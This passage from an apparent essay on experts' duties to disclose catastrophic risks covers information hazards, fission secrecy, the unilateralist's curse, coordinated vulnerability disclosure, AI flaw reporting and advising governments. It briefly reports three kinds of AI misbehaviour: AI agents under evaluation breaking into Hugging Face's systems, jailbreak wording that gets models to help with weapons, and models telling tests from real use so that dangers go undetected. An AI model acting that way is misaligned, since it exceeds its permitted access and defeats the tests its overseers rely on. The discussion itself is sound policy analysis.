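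An employee of an AI developer is in a harder position. Almost every argument for a duty to inform the public applies, because the employee helps create the risk and may know things about it that outsiders cannot find out. But the employee has also promised confidentiality, may have only part of the picture, and could lose a career by speaking. From the start, the employee has a strong duty to tell someone who can act, beginning with a manager, then the board, then a regulator. The duty to tell the public becomes strong if those people cannot or will not deal with a grave danger, or if the company tells the public the opposite of what it knows. How much the employee must risk depends partly on legal protection and partly on rank. A chief scientist who directed the work is obliged to risk more than a junior engineer whose visa depends on the job.

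The company's leaders have the strongest duty to inform the public, because they decide to impose the risk, control the information, and can publish it without breaking a promise to an employer. If they did so, their employees would seldom have to choose between silence and dismissal. An employee who would lose too much by speaking out can still refuse to reassure people falsely, since declining to sign a misleading statement is usually much safer than exposing one.

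A government adviser's first duty is to the officials who asked for the advice. Confidentiality serves the public, since ministers will not ask frank questions if they expect to read the answers in a newspaper. So the adviser has a strong duty to make sure the warning reaches the person who will decide, and leaving a report with an assistant is not enough. The duty to inform the public belongs first to the government, and the adviser should press it to publish. If ministers misrepresent the advice, or hide a danger that people could protect themselves against, confidentiality no longer serves the public, and the adviser should be prepared to resign and explain why.

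## Withholding dangerous detail and reporting first to companies

The duty to warn people about a danger does not include telling them how to cause it. Bostrom (2011) introduced the usual term for this problem in *Information Hazards*, defining an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could "cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". An expert who publishes a working method cannot take it back by issuing a correction, as they could with a false claim.

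Suppose a researcher finds that a bank's website lets strangers into customers' accounts. Announcing that the site has a serious flaw would let customers move their money. Explaining that the fault lies in how the site resets passwords would let other specialists check the claim and look for the same mistake elsewhere. Publishing the exact steps for getting in would help a few engineers repair the site, but would otherwise mostly help thieves.

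The public has a claim to know that a danger exists, whether that claim rests on consent or on self-government. Voters need to know that a technology could cause a pandemic, but they do not need the laboratory protocol. It is harder to decide who should be told how the danger works. Independent specialists need an explanation to avoid taking the warning on trust, but it also shortens an attacker's search. Often the expert can give the explanation to a few people who can check it, and publish their verdict. Hardly anyone needs the method itself, so an expert should normally share it only with people building a defence.

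Announcing that an attack is possible can do harm even if the details are withheld. If no attacker has thought of it, learning that it is possible may help them more than anything else. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's categories, distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea creates a risk without a detailed specification. It also lists attention hazards, where drawing attention to known facts increases a risk.

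An explanation that was safe when only a specialist could turn it into a method may also become dangerous as tools improve. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), a statement by Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, reports that attackers with AI can now study a software patch and work out almost immediately how to exploit the flaw it fixes.

### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

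In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom and release energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released further neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. Fission was already public knowledge, so Szilard tried to keep secret the measurements that would show whether a chain reaction could work. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to raise the possibility of withholding results. He also persuaded his colleagues in New York, including a reluctant Enrico Fermi, to delay their papers.

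Joliot-Curie's group published anyway. In March it reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The New York physicists then gave up and published too. In April the Paris group estimated that each fission releases about 3.5 neutrons, which was too high but more than enough for a chain reaction. Within days the chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to the German army about the prospect of nuclear explosives.

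Secrecy worked better in 1940. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which could ask authors to delay publication. Fermi and Szilard withheld their finding that very pure graphite would suit a reactor. German physicists had tested graphite that was less pure than they realised, and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed them down.

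The physicists could withhold results that only they had, but not an idea that hundreds of people already understood. An expert who suddenly stops publishing may protect a method but also confirm that there is something to look for. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on fission, inferred that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

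### When any one person can publish

Szilard's plan of 1939 needed everyone's cooperation, so one refusal was enough to end it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations like this, in which any one of several people can take a step that affects the rest. Even if all of them care only about the common good, someone will take the step more often than is best. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder has often paid too much. Similarly, the person who publishes a dangerous finding is likely to be the one who most underestimates the harm.

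Suppose that 20 people know a dangerous method, that publishing it would be a mistake, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A group whose members are each right 95% of the time will therefore publish by mistake about two times in three.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people give up some of their freedom to act on their own judgement. The simplest way to follow it is to decide jointly. But a group can also wrongly keep silent. Experts tend to be cautious, so suppose that when publishing is right, each of the 20 has only a 40% chance of recognising this. The table shows how often each rule then leads to a mistake.

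| Rule | Chance of wrongly publishing | Chance of wrongly staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 64% | 0.004% |
| Three people must agree | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| A majority of 11 must agree | Under one in a billion | 87% |

On these numbers, a majority vote nearly eliminates reckless publication but suppresses most of the findings people ought to know. Requiring the agreement of just two colleagues prevents most of the damage while suppressing very few of those findings. The figures assume that the 20 people make their mistakes independently. If they have all relied on the same faulty paper, agreement among three of them is much weaker evidence that they are right.

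*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that defends acting alone, notes that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. The Manhattan Project illustrates the essay's case, since the people who knew about the plan to use the bomb would hardly have voted to let Rabinowitch reveal it. But he wanted to reveal a decision, not the design of the bomb. The principle is much easier to defend when the information at issue is a dangerous method than when it is the existence of a danger.

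A group that withholds a finding can still publish it later, but publication cannot be undone. This favours waiting only if someone raises the question again, so the group should set a date for reconsidering its decision. It should also include someone who gains nothing from silence, since a committee of a company's employees may withhold a finding mainly to protect the company's reputation.

Someone who has to decide alone can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse doesn't apply to all agents as such, one reason being that people who know about it can take it into account. Suppose a researcher starts at even odds and concludes "publish" half the time when publishing is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong. Concluding "publish" then raises the odds that publishing is right to 10 to 1. But if three equally good colleagues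 have examined the same finding and chosen not to publish, the odds fall to 10 × (0.5/0.95)³, or about 1.5 to 1. The researcher's confidence should drop from 91% to 59%, which is a good reason to call the colleagues first. Their silence is evidence only if they were free to speak, and employees bound by confidentiality agreements often are not.

### Mirror life and DNA screening

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. They feared that these bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had worked towards mirror cells. The group examined the danger with specialists in fields such as immunology and ecology before going public, and released a technical report of about 300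 pages so that others could check their reasoning. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe.

The warning drew attention to a possible weapon, but the scientists had good reasons to publish it. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would take a large effort to make, so few people could misuse the idea soon. They most needed to dissuade ordinary researchers, whom a private message to a company or ministry could not have reached. Scientists also give up less when a warning comes before anyone has built a career or an industry on the work.

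Critics could test the argument for restrictions in 2025 because the original group had made it public instead of sharing it only with governments. Scientists discussed the risk at conferences in Paris and Manchester, where they disagreed mainly about which earlier steps toward mirror life to restrict. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China studies mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* that mirror life was still far out of reach and that research on the molecules should continue. The original group had also wanted to protect some of that research because it might lead to new drugs.

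Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences. In 2023 a Microsoft team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz found that the software could miss some sequences designed with AI. The team told screening providers and biosecurity organisations in confidence, and spent about ten months working with them on improvements. Providers were able to update their software before the study appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The updated tools caught on average about 97% of the designs that the team thought most likely to be harmful.

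The published paper left out the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, holds them and gives applicants different levels of access after checking who they are and why they want the material. A sceptic with a legitimate purpose can therefore examine the evidence even though it is not public. This depends on the organisation's willingness to admit critics, because the study would be impossible to test if it refused them. Still, the arrangement is better than releasing the evidence to everyone or asking people to trust Microsoft.

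### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The Microsoft team treated the gap in DNA screening much as security researchers treat a flaw in software. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after an agreed time. The delay protects users during the repair, and the prospect of publication gives the company a reason to hurry.

Someone who finds a software flaw first has to decide whom to notify. This is the company that sells the software or, if it is open source, the maintainers, who are often volunteers. If the flaw affects many products, the finder can ask a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to contact everyone concerned.

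The report should give the recipient enough detail to reproduce the problem. It should name the affected version, describe what an attacker could do and how the finder knows, and suggest a fix where possible. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* adds rules for flaws an AI model has found. A human researcher should normally confirm the flaw, the report should state that AI discovered it, and Anthropic should try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports.

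The finder then sets a deadline. Project Zero introduced deadlines because it worried that companies were taking too long to release repairs. Project Zero (2019) calculated that companies had fixed 95.5% of the flaws it reported before their deadlines ran out, so few companies can have found the deadlines impossible to meet. Without a comparison group, though, we can't tell how many of the flaws they would have fixed anyway. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which the team has since replaced, a company had 90 days to release a repair, and its users normally had another 30 to install it before Project Zero published the details. If the company released the repair on day 47, for example, Project Zero published on day 77.

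If the company does nothing, the finder can go to an outside coordinator. From January 2027 Anthropic aims to do this after 15 days without a reply, and to publish when the deadline runs out. The finder can also put pressure on the company by telling the public that a flaw exists without revealing how it works. Under a trial that Willis (2025) announced for Project Zero, the team says publicly within about a week of reporting a flaw that it has done so, and names the company, the product and the date the deadline expires.

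As the last step, Anthropic will generally release full technical details 30 days after a repair becomes available, so that people have time to install it. Until then, Anthropic (2026) lists a "hash" of each finding, a short code calculated from its text, in a public ledger. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the text, but if the text changes, the code no longer matches. When the company publishes a finding, outsiders can therefore confirm that it hasn't been rewritten. AI safety researchers could use the same technique to show that they had recorded a dangerous test result by a certain date, though not that the result was correct.

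### Why AI flaws are harder to report

Programmers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines of code. There may be no equivalent fix when a user finds wording that gets an AI model to help with a weapon. A developer who receives a report of the wording can retrain the model or add a filter, but a slightly different wording may still work. The developer may therefore be unable to tell whether the flaw is fixed, so a policy that allows publication after a fix gives little guidance on when to publish.

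The same wording may also work on competing models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could plausibly have the same weakness, so the person who finds the flaw has to contact every developer separately. If 20 developers are affected and three have fixed the problem by the deadline, publishing the method exposes the users of the other 17. If the finder waits for all 20, publication depends on the slowest developer. A company that has released a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

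Outside researchers also have weak legal protection. A company's terms of use may forbid the kind of testing that reveals dangerous behaviour, so a researcher who reports a flaw may have to admit to breaking them. Some evidence is illegal to possess. If a model produces sexual images of children, a researcher may commit a crime by saving the output or attaching it to a report, and few reporting systems explain what to do instead.

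*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and many colleagues, proposed borrowing from software security. It recommended standard reports, disclosure programmes that cover every kind of AI flaw, and a shared system for sending reports to all affected developers. It also asked companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish researchers who test systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) made similar recommendations and described how coordination centres could distribute the reports. For example, Meta could subscribe to every report about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to every report about cybersecurity.

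Practice was still far from these proposals when Longpre and colleagues examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents for their 2026 paper. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting systems. Even people who find the right company can choose the wrong channel. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, excludes adversarial testing of its models and asks people to email such problems to a separate address.

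Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to many developers, databases and coordinators. This removes much of the clerical work, but they acknowledge that difficult questions about liability remain. A safe harbour from one company would not bind its competitors, whose models a researcher may need to test to learn how far a flaw extends. It would not bind prosecutors either, so only legislation could protect researchers fully. A shared system that stored unfixed flaws in one place could become a target for attackers, but the form avoids this by storing nothing centrally.

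### The backlog of 2026

Coordinated disclosure assumes that finding a flaw is the hard part, and that someone has time to fix it once they know. AI has undermined that assumption. Since April 2026 Anthropic has run Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models to find flaws in widely used software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the company's count that by 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed 97. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 repairs. The share repaired had doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still open had tripled to about 4,460.

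Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found fewer repairs, counting 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). The gap between 217 and 629 seems to come from Anthropic's own records. In September, Garrity had already noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the company's headline total was 421 repairs while its ledger showed 202.

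Neither count proves that maintainers are ignoring the reports. More than half of the reported flaws were added to the ledger after Garrity's September review, so many maintainers may have had only a few weeks to deal with them. Maintainers also have to sort real flaws from mistakes. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every finding. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were confirmed flaws of low severity.

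Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and roughly 28,000 of them had not gone to a reviewer or a maintainer, an even larger backlog. Many may be false. The rest are dangers that the company could disclose to the people responsible but has not yet had the staff to check. Garrity (2026) estimated in June, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear at the pace of the first two months.

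### What the backlog means for deadlines

In November 2026, both Project Zero and Anthropic announced that they would give overloaded maintainers less time to fix flaws. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not anyone has fixed the flaw. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduced the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change applies to flaws reported from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

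Both organisations argue that if one model can find a flaw, an attacker with another model can find it too. Some evidence supports this. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. The increase is partly due to more people sending reports, but attackers can use the same tools. Garrity also found that maintainers had repaired 18 of the flaws listed in Anthropic's ledger before the company reported them.

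A simple calculation shows when a shorter deadline helps. Suppose that attackers have a 20% chance each month of finding a given flaw, and that under a 90-day deadline maintainers always finish the repair on the last day. Attackers then find the flaw in time with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Under a 30-day deadline they have a 20% chance of finding it before a repair, but if the deadline passes without one, publication gives it to all of them. If *f* is the share of flaws that maintainers repair within 30 days, the shorter deadline is better when

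0.2*f* + (1 − *f*) < 0.49,

that is, when *f* is above about 64%. If attackers had only a 2% chance each month, maintainers would have to repair about 96% in time. Faster rediscovery therefore strengthens the case for short deadlines, but they still do more harm than good if maintainers cannot meet them. The model is somewhat too harsh on publication, because users who learn of an unrepaired flaw can sometimes protect themselves by switching off the affected feature.

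Whether maintainers can repair that many depends on how many reports they receive at once. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that a serious flaw takes about two weeks to repair on average, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. At that rate, a volunteer who received ten such reports on the same day and handled them one at a time would finish six within 90 days but only two within 30. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins said that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Companies consulted by Project Zero worried that those unable to meet a deadline might stop trying, so the team shortened its deadlines in stages.

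Anthropic's policy is more flexible, since it allows a 14-day extension if a maintainer is making progress. But a deadline that often slips puts less pressure on maintainers. In June Garrity found ten flaws that were past Anthropic's 90-day limit and still unpublished, and in November the company gave maintainers another 30 days on overdue serious flaws. Agreeing on a pace before sending the reports is a better way to ease the burden on maintainers, because the deadline can then remain credible.

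The two organisations also disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Silvanovich argues that they should not, because a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but publishing a severe flaw before anyone has repaired it also does more harm. The better argument for Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws is that it shows busy maintainers what to repair first, though only if the severity ratings are accurate. In September Garrity compared the ratings for ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic says it will generally accept the maintainer's rating.

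Deadlines work because the company can repair the flaw before the expert publishes it, which makes publication fairly harmless. If a model can help someone build a weapon and nobody knows how to prevent it, publishing the method after 30 days would endanger everyone. The expert can still set a deadline, but should not threaten to publish the method. When the deadline passes, the expert can announce that the danger exists, name the company and the date of the report, and give the evidence in confidence to a public body with the power to act on it.

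## Advising governments and legislators

A public body that receives expert evidence about a catastrophic risk will usually ask the expert what to do. Answering honestly takes care, because the decision depends on both the facts and what the government ought to value, and the expert has authority only on the facts.

### Pielke's four roles

Suppose a minister asks whether to restrict AI models that anyone can download and that might help someone make a biological weapon. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who studies science policy, described four ways an expert can respond to a policymaker's question.

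| Role | What the expert does | Reply to the minister |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Publishes research and takes no interest in the decision | "Here are our results on how well these models answer questions about virology." |
| Science arbiter | Answers the factual questions the minister asks | "You asked whether a company can recall a model after people have downloaded it. It can't." |
| Honest broker | Sets out the options and what each would do | "You could do nothing, require tests before release, limit the models to vetted users, or ban them. Here is who would gain and lose from each." |
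| Issue advocate | Argues for one option | "Ban them. I think the danger outweighs the loss to research." |

Pielke considers all four roles legitimate, and thinks the right one depends on the dispute. When a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so people mainly need an arbiter who can tell them where it is heading. Facts alone will not settle an argument about abortion, because people want different things. The minister's question is more like the argument about abortion, since people disagree about how much open research is worth and scientists disagree about the danger. An arbiter's answers would therefore be of limited help to the minister.

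Pielke worries most about what he calls stealth issue advocacy, arguing for a policy while appearing only to report the science. An adviser who says "the science shows that we must ban these models" is doing this. Research might show that a model raises an amateur's chance of making a weapon from one in a million to one in 100,000, but no experiment can show that this increase matters more than the drawbacks of a ban.

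An adviser who changes roles without saying so misleads the minister, who will trust an advocate's claims less than an arbiter's. A minister who knows that the adviser wants a ban will ask what the other side thinks, but one who believes they have heard every reasonable option has no reason to ask. An adviser who quietly drops an option has therefore made part of the decision for the minister. The adviser can play several roles in one meeting by announcing each change, for example by saying, "Those are the options. If you want my own view, it is this."

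Pielke thinks a committee with varied expertise usually makes a better honest broker than one person. Even a committee has to judge which options are serious enough to list, so its list is never quite neutral, but members who disagree can notice what the others have left out.

### Values inside the numbers

The facts an adviser reports can also reflect values. Climate economists estimate the cost of warming with integrated assessment models, which combine a simple model of the climate with one of the economy. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the probability of extreme warming has a "fat tail", meaning it shrinks so slowly as warming increases that unlikely but ruinous outcomes can account for most of the total cost.

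Suppose warming will probably cost 2% of the world's income, but has a 1% chance of destroying 90% of it. Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more if you are already poor. One common way to model this is to measure hardship at income *c* as 1/*c*, where income without warming is 1. The certain income that would be exactly as bad as this gamble satisfies

1/*c* = 0.99/0.98 + 0.01/0.1 ≈ 1.11,

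so *c* is about 0.90. The gamble is as bad as losing 10% of income for certain, five times the figure from a model that omits the catastrophe.

*Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, a paper on climate economics, argues that economists who ignore or downplay such catastrophes probably breach their duties as advisers, which include stating uncertainty honestly and managing some of the risks of being wrong. William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known of these models, replied to Weitzman that the tail dominates only under special assumptions about its shape and about how people value a near-total loss. The example gives him some support, because cutting the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% reduces the equivalent loss from 10% to about 3%. But nobody can measure which probability is right, which is a reason to show the minister both figures. An adviser who reports only the 2%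 has decided, without the minister's knowledge, that the catastrophe should not count.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) make a broader complaint about existential risk research, the field in which both worked. They argue that its most influential approach combines the hope that technology will turn humans into something better with two moral theories. Total utilitarianism aims for as much wellbeing as possible, including that of people who might exist later, and strong longtermism holds that effects on the distant future should decide many of today's choices. Few people hold all these views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the wider family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

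These assumptions can change what counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that under Bostrom's original definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would. A minister who hears "existential risk" will assume the adviser means everyone dying.

Defenders of the field reply that people can oppose extinction without these theories. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even if it counts only people alive today. For example, cutting the risk of all 340 million Americans dying by one in 10,000 would save 34,000 lives on average. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so that reduction would be worth about $340 billion.

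Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views give reasons to prevent extinction, but deny that these views support strong longtermism. Those reasons are enough to show that governments should take the risk seriously, but they do not settle how much people alive now should give up to reduce it further. That depends on how much weight future people get. Ignoring future people is also a moral choice, so an adviser should say whether the calculation includes them.

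### How two international panels reach their conclusions

Governments have set up two bodies to summarise the science of AI for them, and neither recommends policies. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second report. The other body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN created in 2025 and which published a preliminary report in July 2026.

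The British government appointed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report*. Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair chose the writers and had the final say on the wording. The second edition has more than 30 writers. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and a full draft then went to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers decided which comments to accept. The 2024 rules allowed panel members who still disagreed to have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix, but mention no such option for the writers.

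This matters because the contributors hold very different views. Senior advisers to the 2026 edition included Narayanan, who thinks extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned publicly about extinction. Agreement among such people is impressive. But the text need not represent any one contributor's opinion, so a minister cannot tell from it who would have stated a finding more strongly or weakly.

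Politicians have more say over who sits on the UN panel. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. The secretary-general recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The American delegate complained that the selection had not been transparent, the Inquirer reported.

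A UN panel wrote the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in about three months, over one three-day meeting and more than 60 video calls. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but it instead presents a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that this obscures disagreement. They are right that readers cannot tell whether 25 or 39 members supported a statement. The panel does, however, list subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including how much AI helps people make biological weapons.

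Candidates for the panel must disclose their conflicts of interest, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the report does not include these declarations. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say these omissions are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel, and recommend a searchable database of experts' interests like the European Medicines Agency's. They also ask why catastrophic risk features so prominently, since it matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The article discloses that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed creating the panel.

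Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than a minister might think. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and two of its other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UN panel also cites as a source. The overlap is understandable in a small field.

The UN panel's first thematic brief, from September 2026, is a better model for advisers in one respect, because the panel separated what an incident showed from what might follow (UN press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). In that incident, earlier that summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and did not treat its uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control. Bengio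 made the same distinction to reporters, between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from it (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*). The press release was less careful elsewhere, declaring that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

### The evidence dilemma

Both panels warn governments about an "evidence dilemma". According to Bengio and colleagues, governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

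Rapid progress in AI makes the dilemma worse. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If a law takes 18 months to pass, that length grows by a factor of roughly 6 to 23 over the same period. A legislator who relies on tests from the start of the process will be regulating systems that companies have since replaced.

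In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, favored waiting for evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. Among other objections, he said the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do.

In February 2025 Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They also noted that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more evidence to delay regulation. They concluded that a government that wants evidence should first make sure that someone produces it, for example by requiring AI companies to register their models, commission outside risk assessments and report incidents.

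Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended evidence-based policy in *Science* that July. They wanted scientific understanding, not hype, to guide governments, but they also thought that policy should help produce evidence faster. The two papers' positions were therefore closer than their titles suggest. Casper and Bommasani both later helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

They differ on what to do while the evidence is still missing, and it helps to ask which mistakes a government can undo. A government can repeal a testing requirement, although companies and officials who have adapted to it may resist, but it cannot undo the release of a downloadable model. This difference favours limits on releasing the most worrying models, with an expiry date so that the limits don't outlast the reason for them.

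Legislators can also decide in advance what will happen if tests find a particular danger, so they don't have to start an 18-month process after the discovery. This works only if the tests find the danger, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

### Whether to soften the message

Advisers with a firm opinion may still hesitate to share it. Some people who work on AI policy think governments should stop the development of human-level AI, but expect to lose influence if they say so. They campaign for modest measures instead, and take care not to say anything false.

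Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour wanted a halt to AI development, and found that politicians dismissed them as a minority because others who agreed with them in private would not say so in public. In an October 2023 essay, they called this silence lying. By their definition, people lie if they hide their beliefs in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever their intentions. Leahy and Alfour particularly objected to experts who endorsed responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to add safeguards or pause if their models become dangerous enough, without saying that they would prefer a halt.

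Suppose that 60 of 100 experts favour a halt but only 12 of them say so, while all 40 opponents speak freely. Although none of these 52 experts says anything false, a minister who listens to them concludes that 23% of experts want a halt, when the true figure is 60%.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that softening warnings about AI doesn't work. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that AI might help Iranians build nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, and that superintelligence might start wiping people out within three years.

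Soares also describes how people reacted, before publication, to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Of seven national security professionals asked for an endorsement, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is encouraging for Soares, but praising a book is much easier than voting for a law. Most elected officials declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book privately had agreed to do so publicly, as the cautious advisers would have predicted.

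The veto of California's SB 1047 is also inconclusive. Soares had advised the bill's drafters to talk openly about extinction, and he thought it failed because politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry. A friend who had helped write it thought a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations. In 2025 California passed a milder law, which mainly requires large developers to be more open about safety. That is some evidence for the friend's view, although nobody has tried presenting a bill as openly as Soares advised.

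Many commenters on Leahy and Alfour's essay rejected the word "lying". One common objection was that leaving something out differs from stating a falsehood, and that treating the two alike makes honest discussion harder. Another was that the essay misdescribed what people believed. Paul Christiano, a researcher whom the essay criticised by name, replied that he had often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk. Others were unsure which kind of pause would help. One commenter thought that well-enforced scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% and that a pause which spared computer hardware might achieve little, and so was not concealing support for a halt.

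Another defence of waiting to raise larger dangers is that officials learn to trust people who help them with problems they can solve now, and will listen to those people about larger dangers later. OliviaJ, who had worked for Leahy's company, says in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue with habryka, that moving to Washington made her more sympathetic to people who work with government. She still agreed that unstated beliefs make it harder for others to be honest. The defence is reasonable as long as the adviser eventually mentions the larger danger, but an official who later finds out what the adviser thought may wonder what else they left out.

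The commenters also disagreed about an answer that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, gave at a Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters had asked several witnesses about catastrophic risks from AI, and Matheny's answer amounted to "I don't know". One commenter thought this was misleading if, as they suspected, Matheny privately took the danger seriously. Another watched the recording and replied that the senator had ended by asking how soon the problem might arrive, so the answer could have been honest. Nobody in the discussion knew what Matheny believed. A witness can avoid this ambiguity by addressing both whether the danger is real and when it might arrive, for example by saying, "I think the danger is real, but I don't know when we will face it."

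Leahy and Alfour's definition is too broad to use as a general rule. A biologist explaining a bill on DNA screening does not deceive anyone by leaving out their opinions on superintelligence. But Leahy and Alfour are right about an adviser who presents a modest measure as the best policy while privately thinking it hopelessly inadequate. The minister has asked for the adviser's judgement and wrongly believes the adviser has given it. In Pielke's terms, the adviser is a stealth advocate, even if the measure is good. An adviser can honestly support a modest measure by saying, "I would stop this research if I could. I don't think you can pass that this year, and the testing bill is worth having anyway."

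### A procedure for briefing a minister

A briefing that is short enough to use will leave a great deal out, so the adviser should settle in advance what has to stay in. For the minister who asked about downloadable models, the steps might be:

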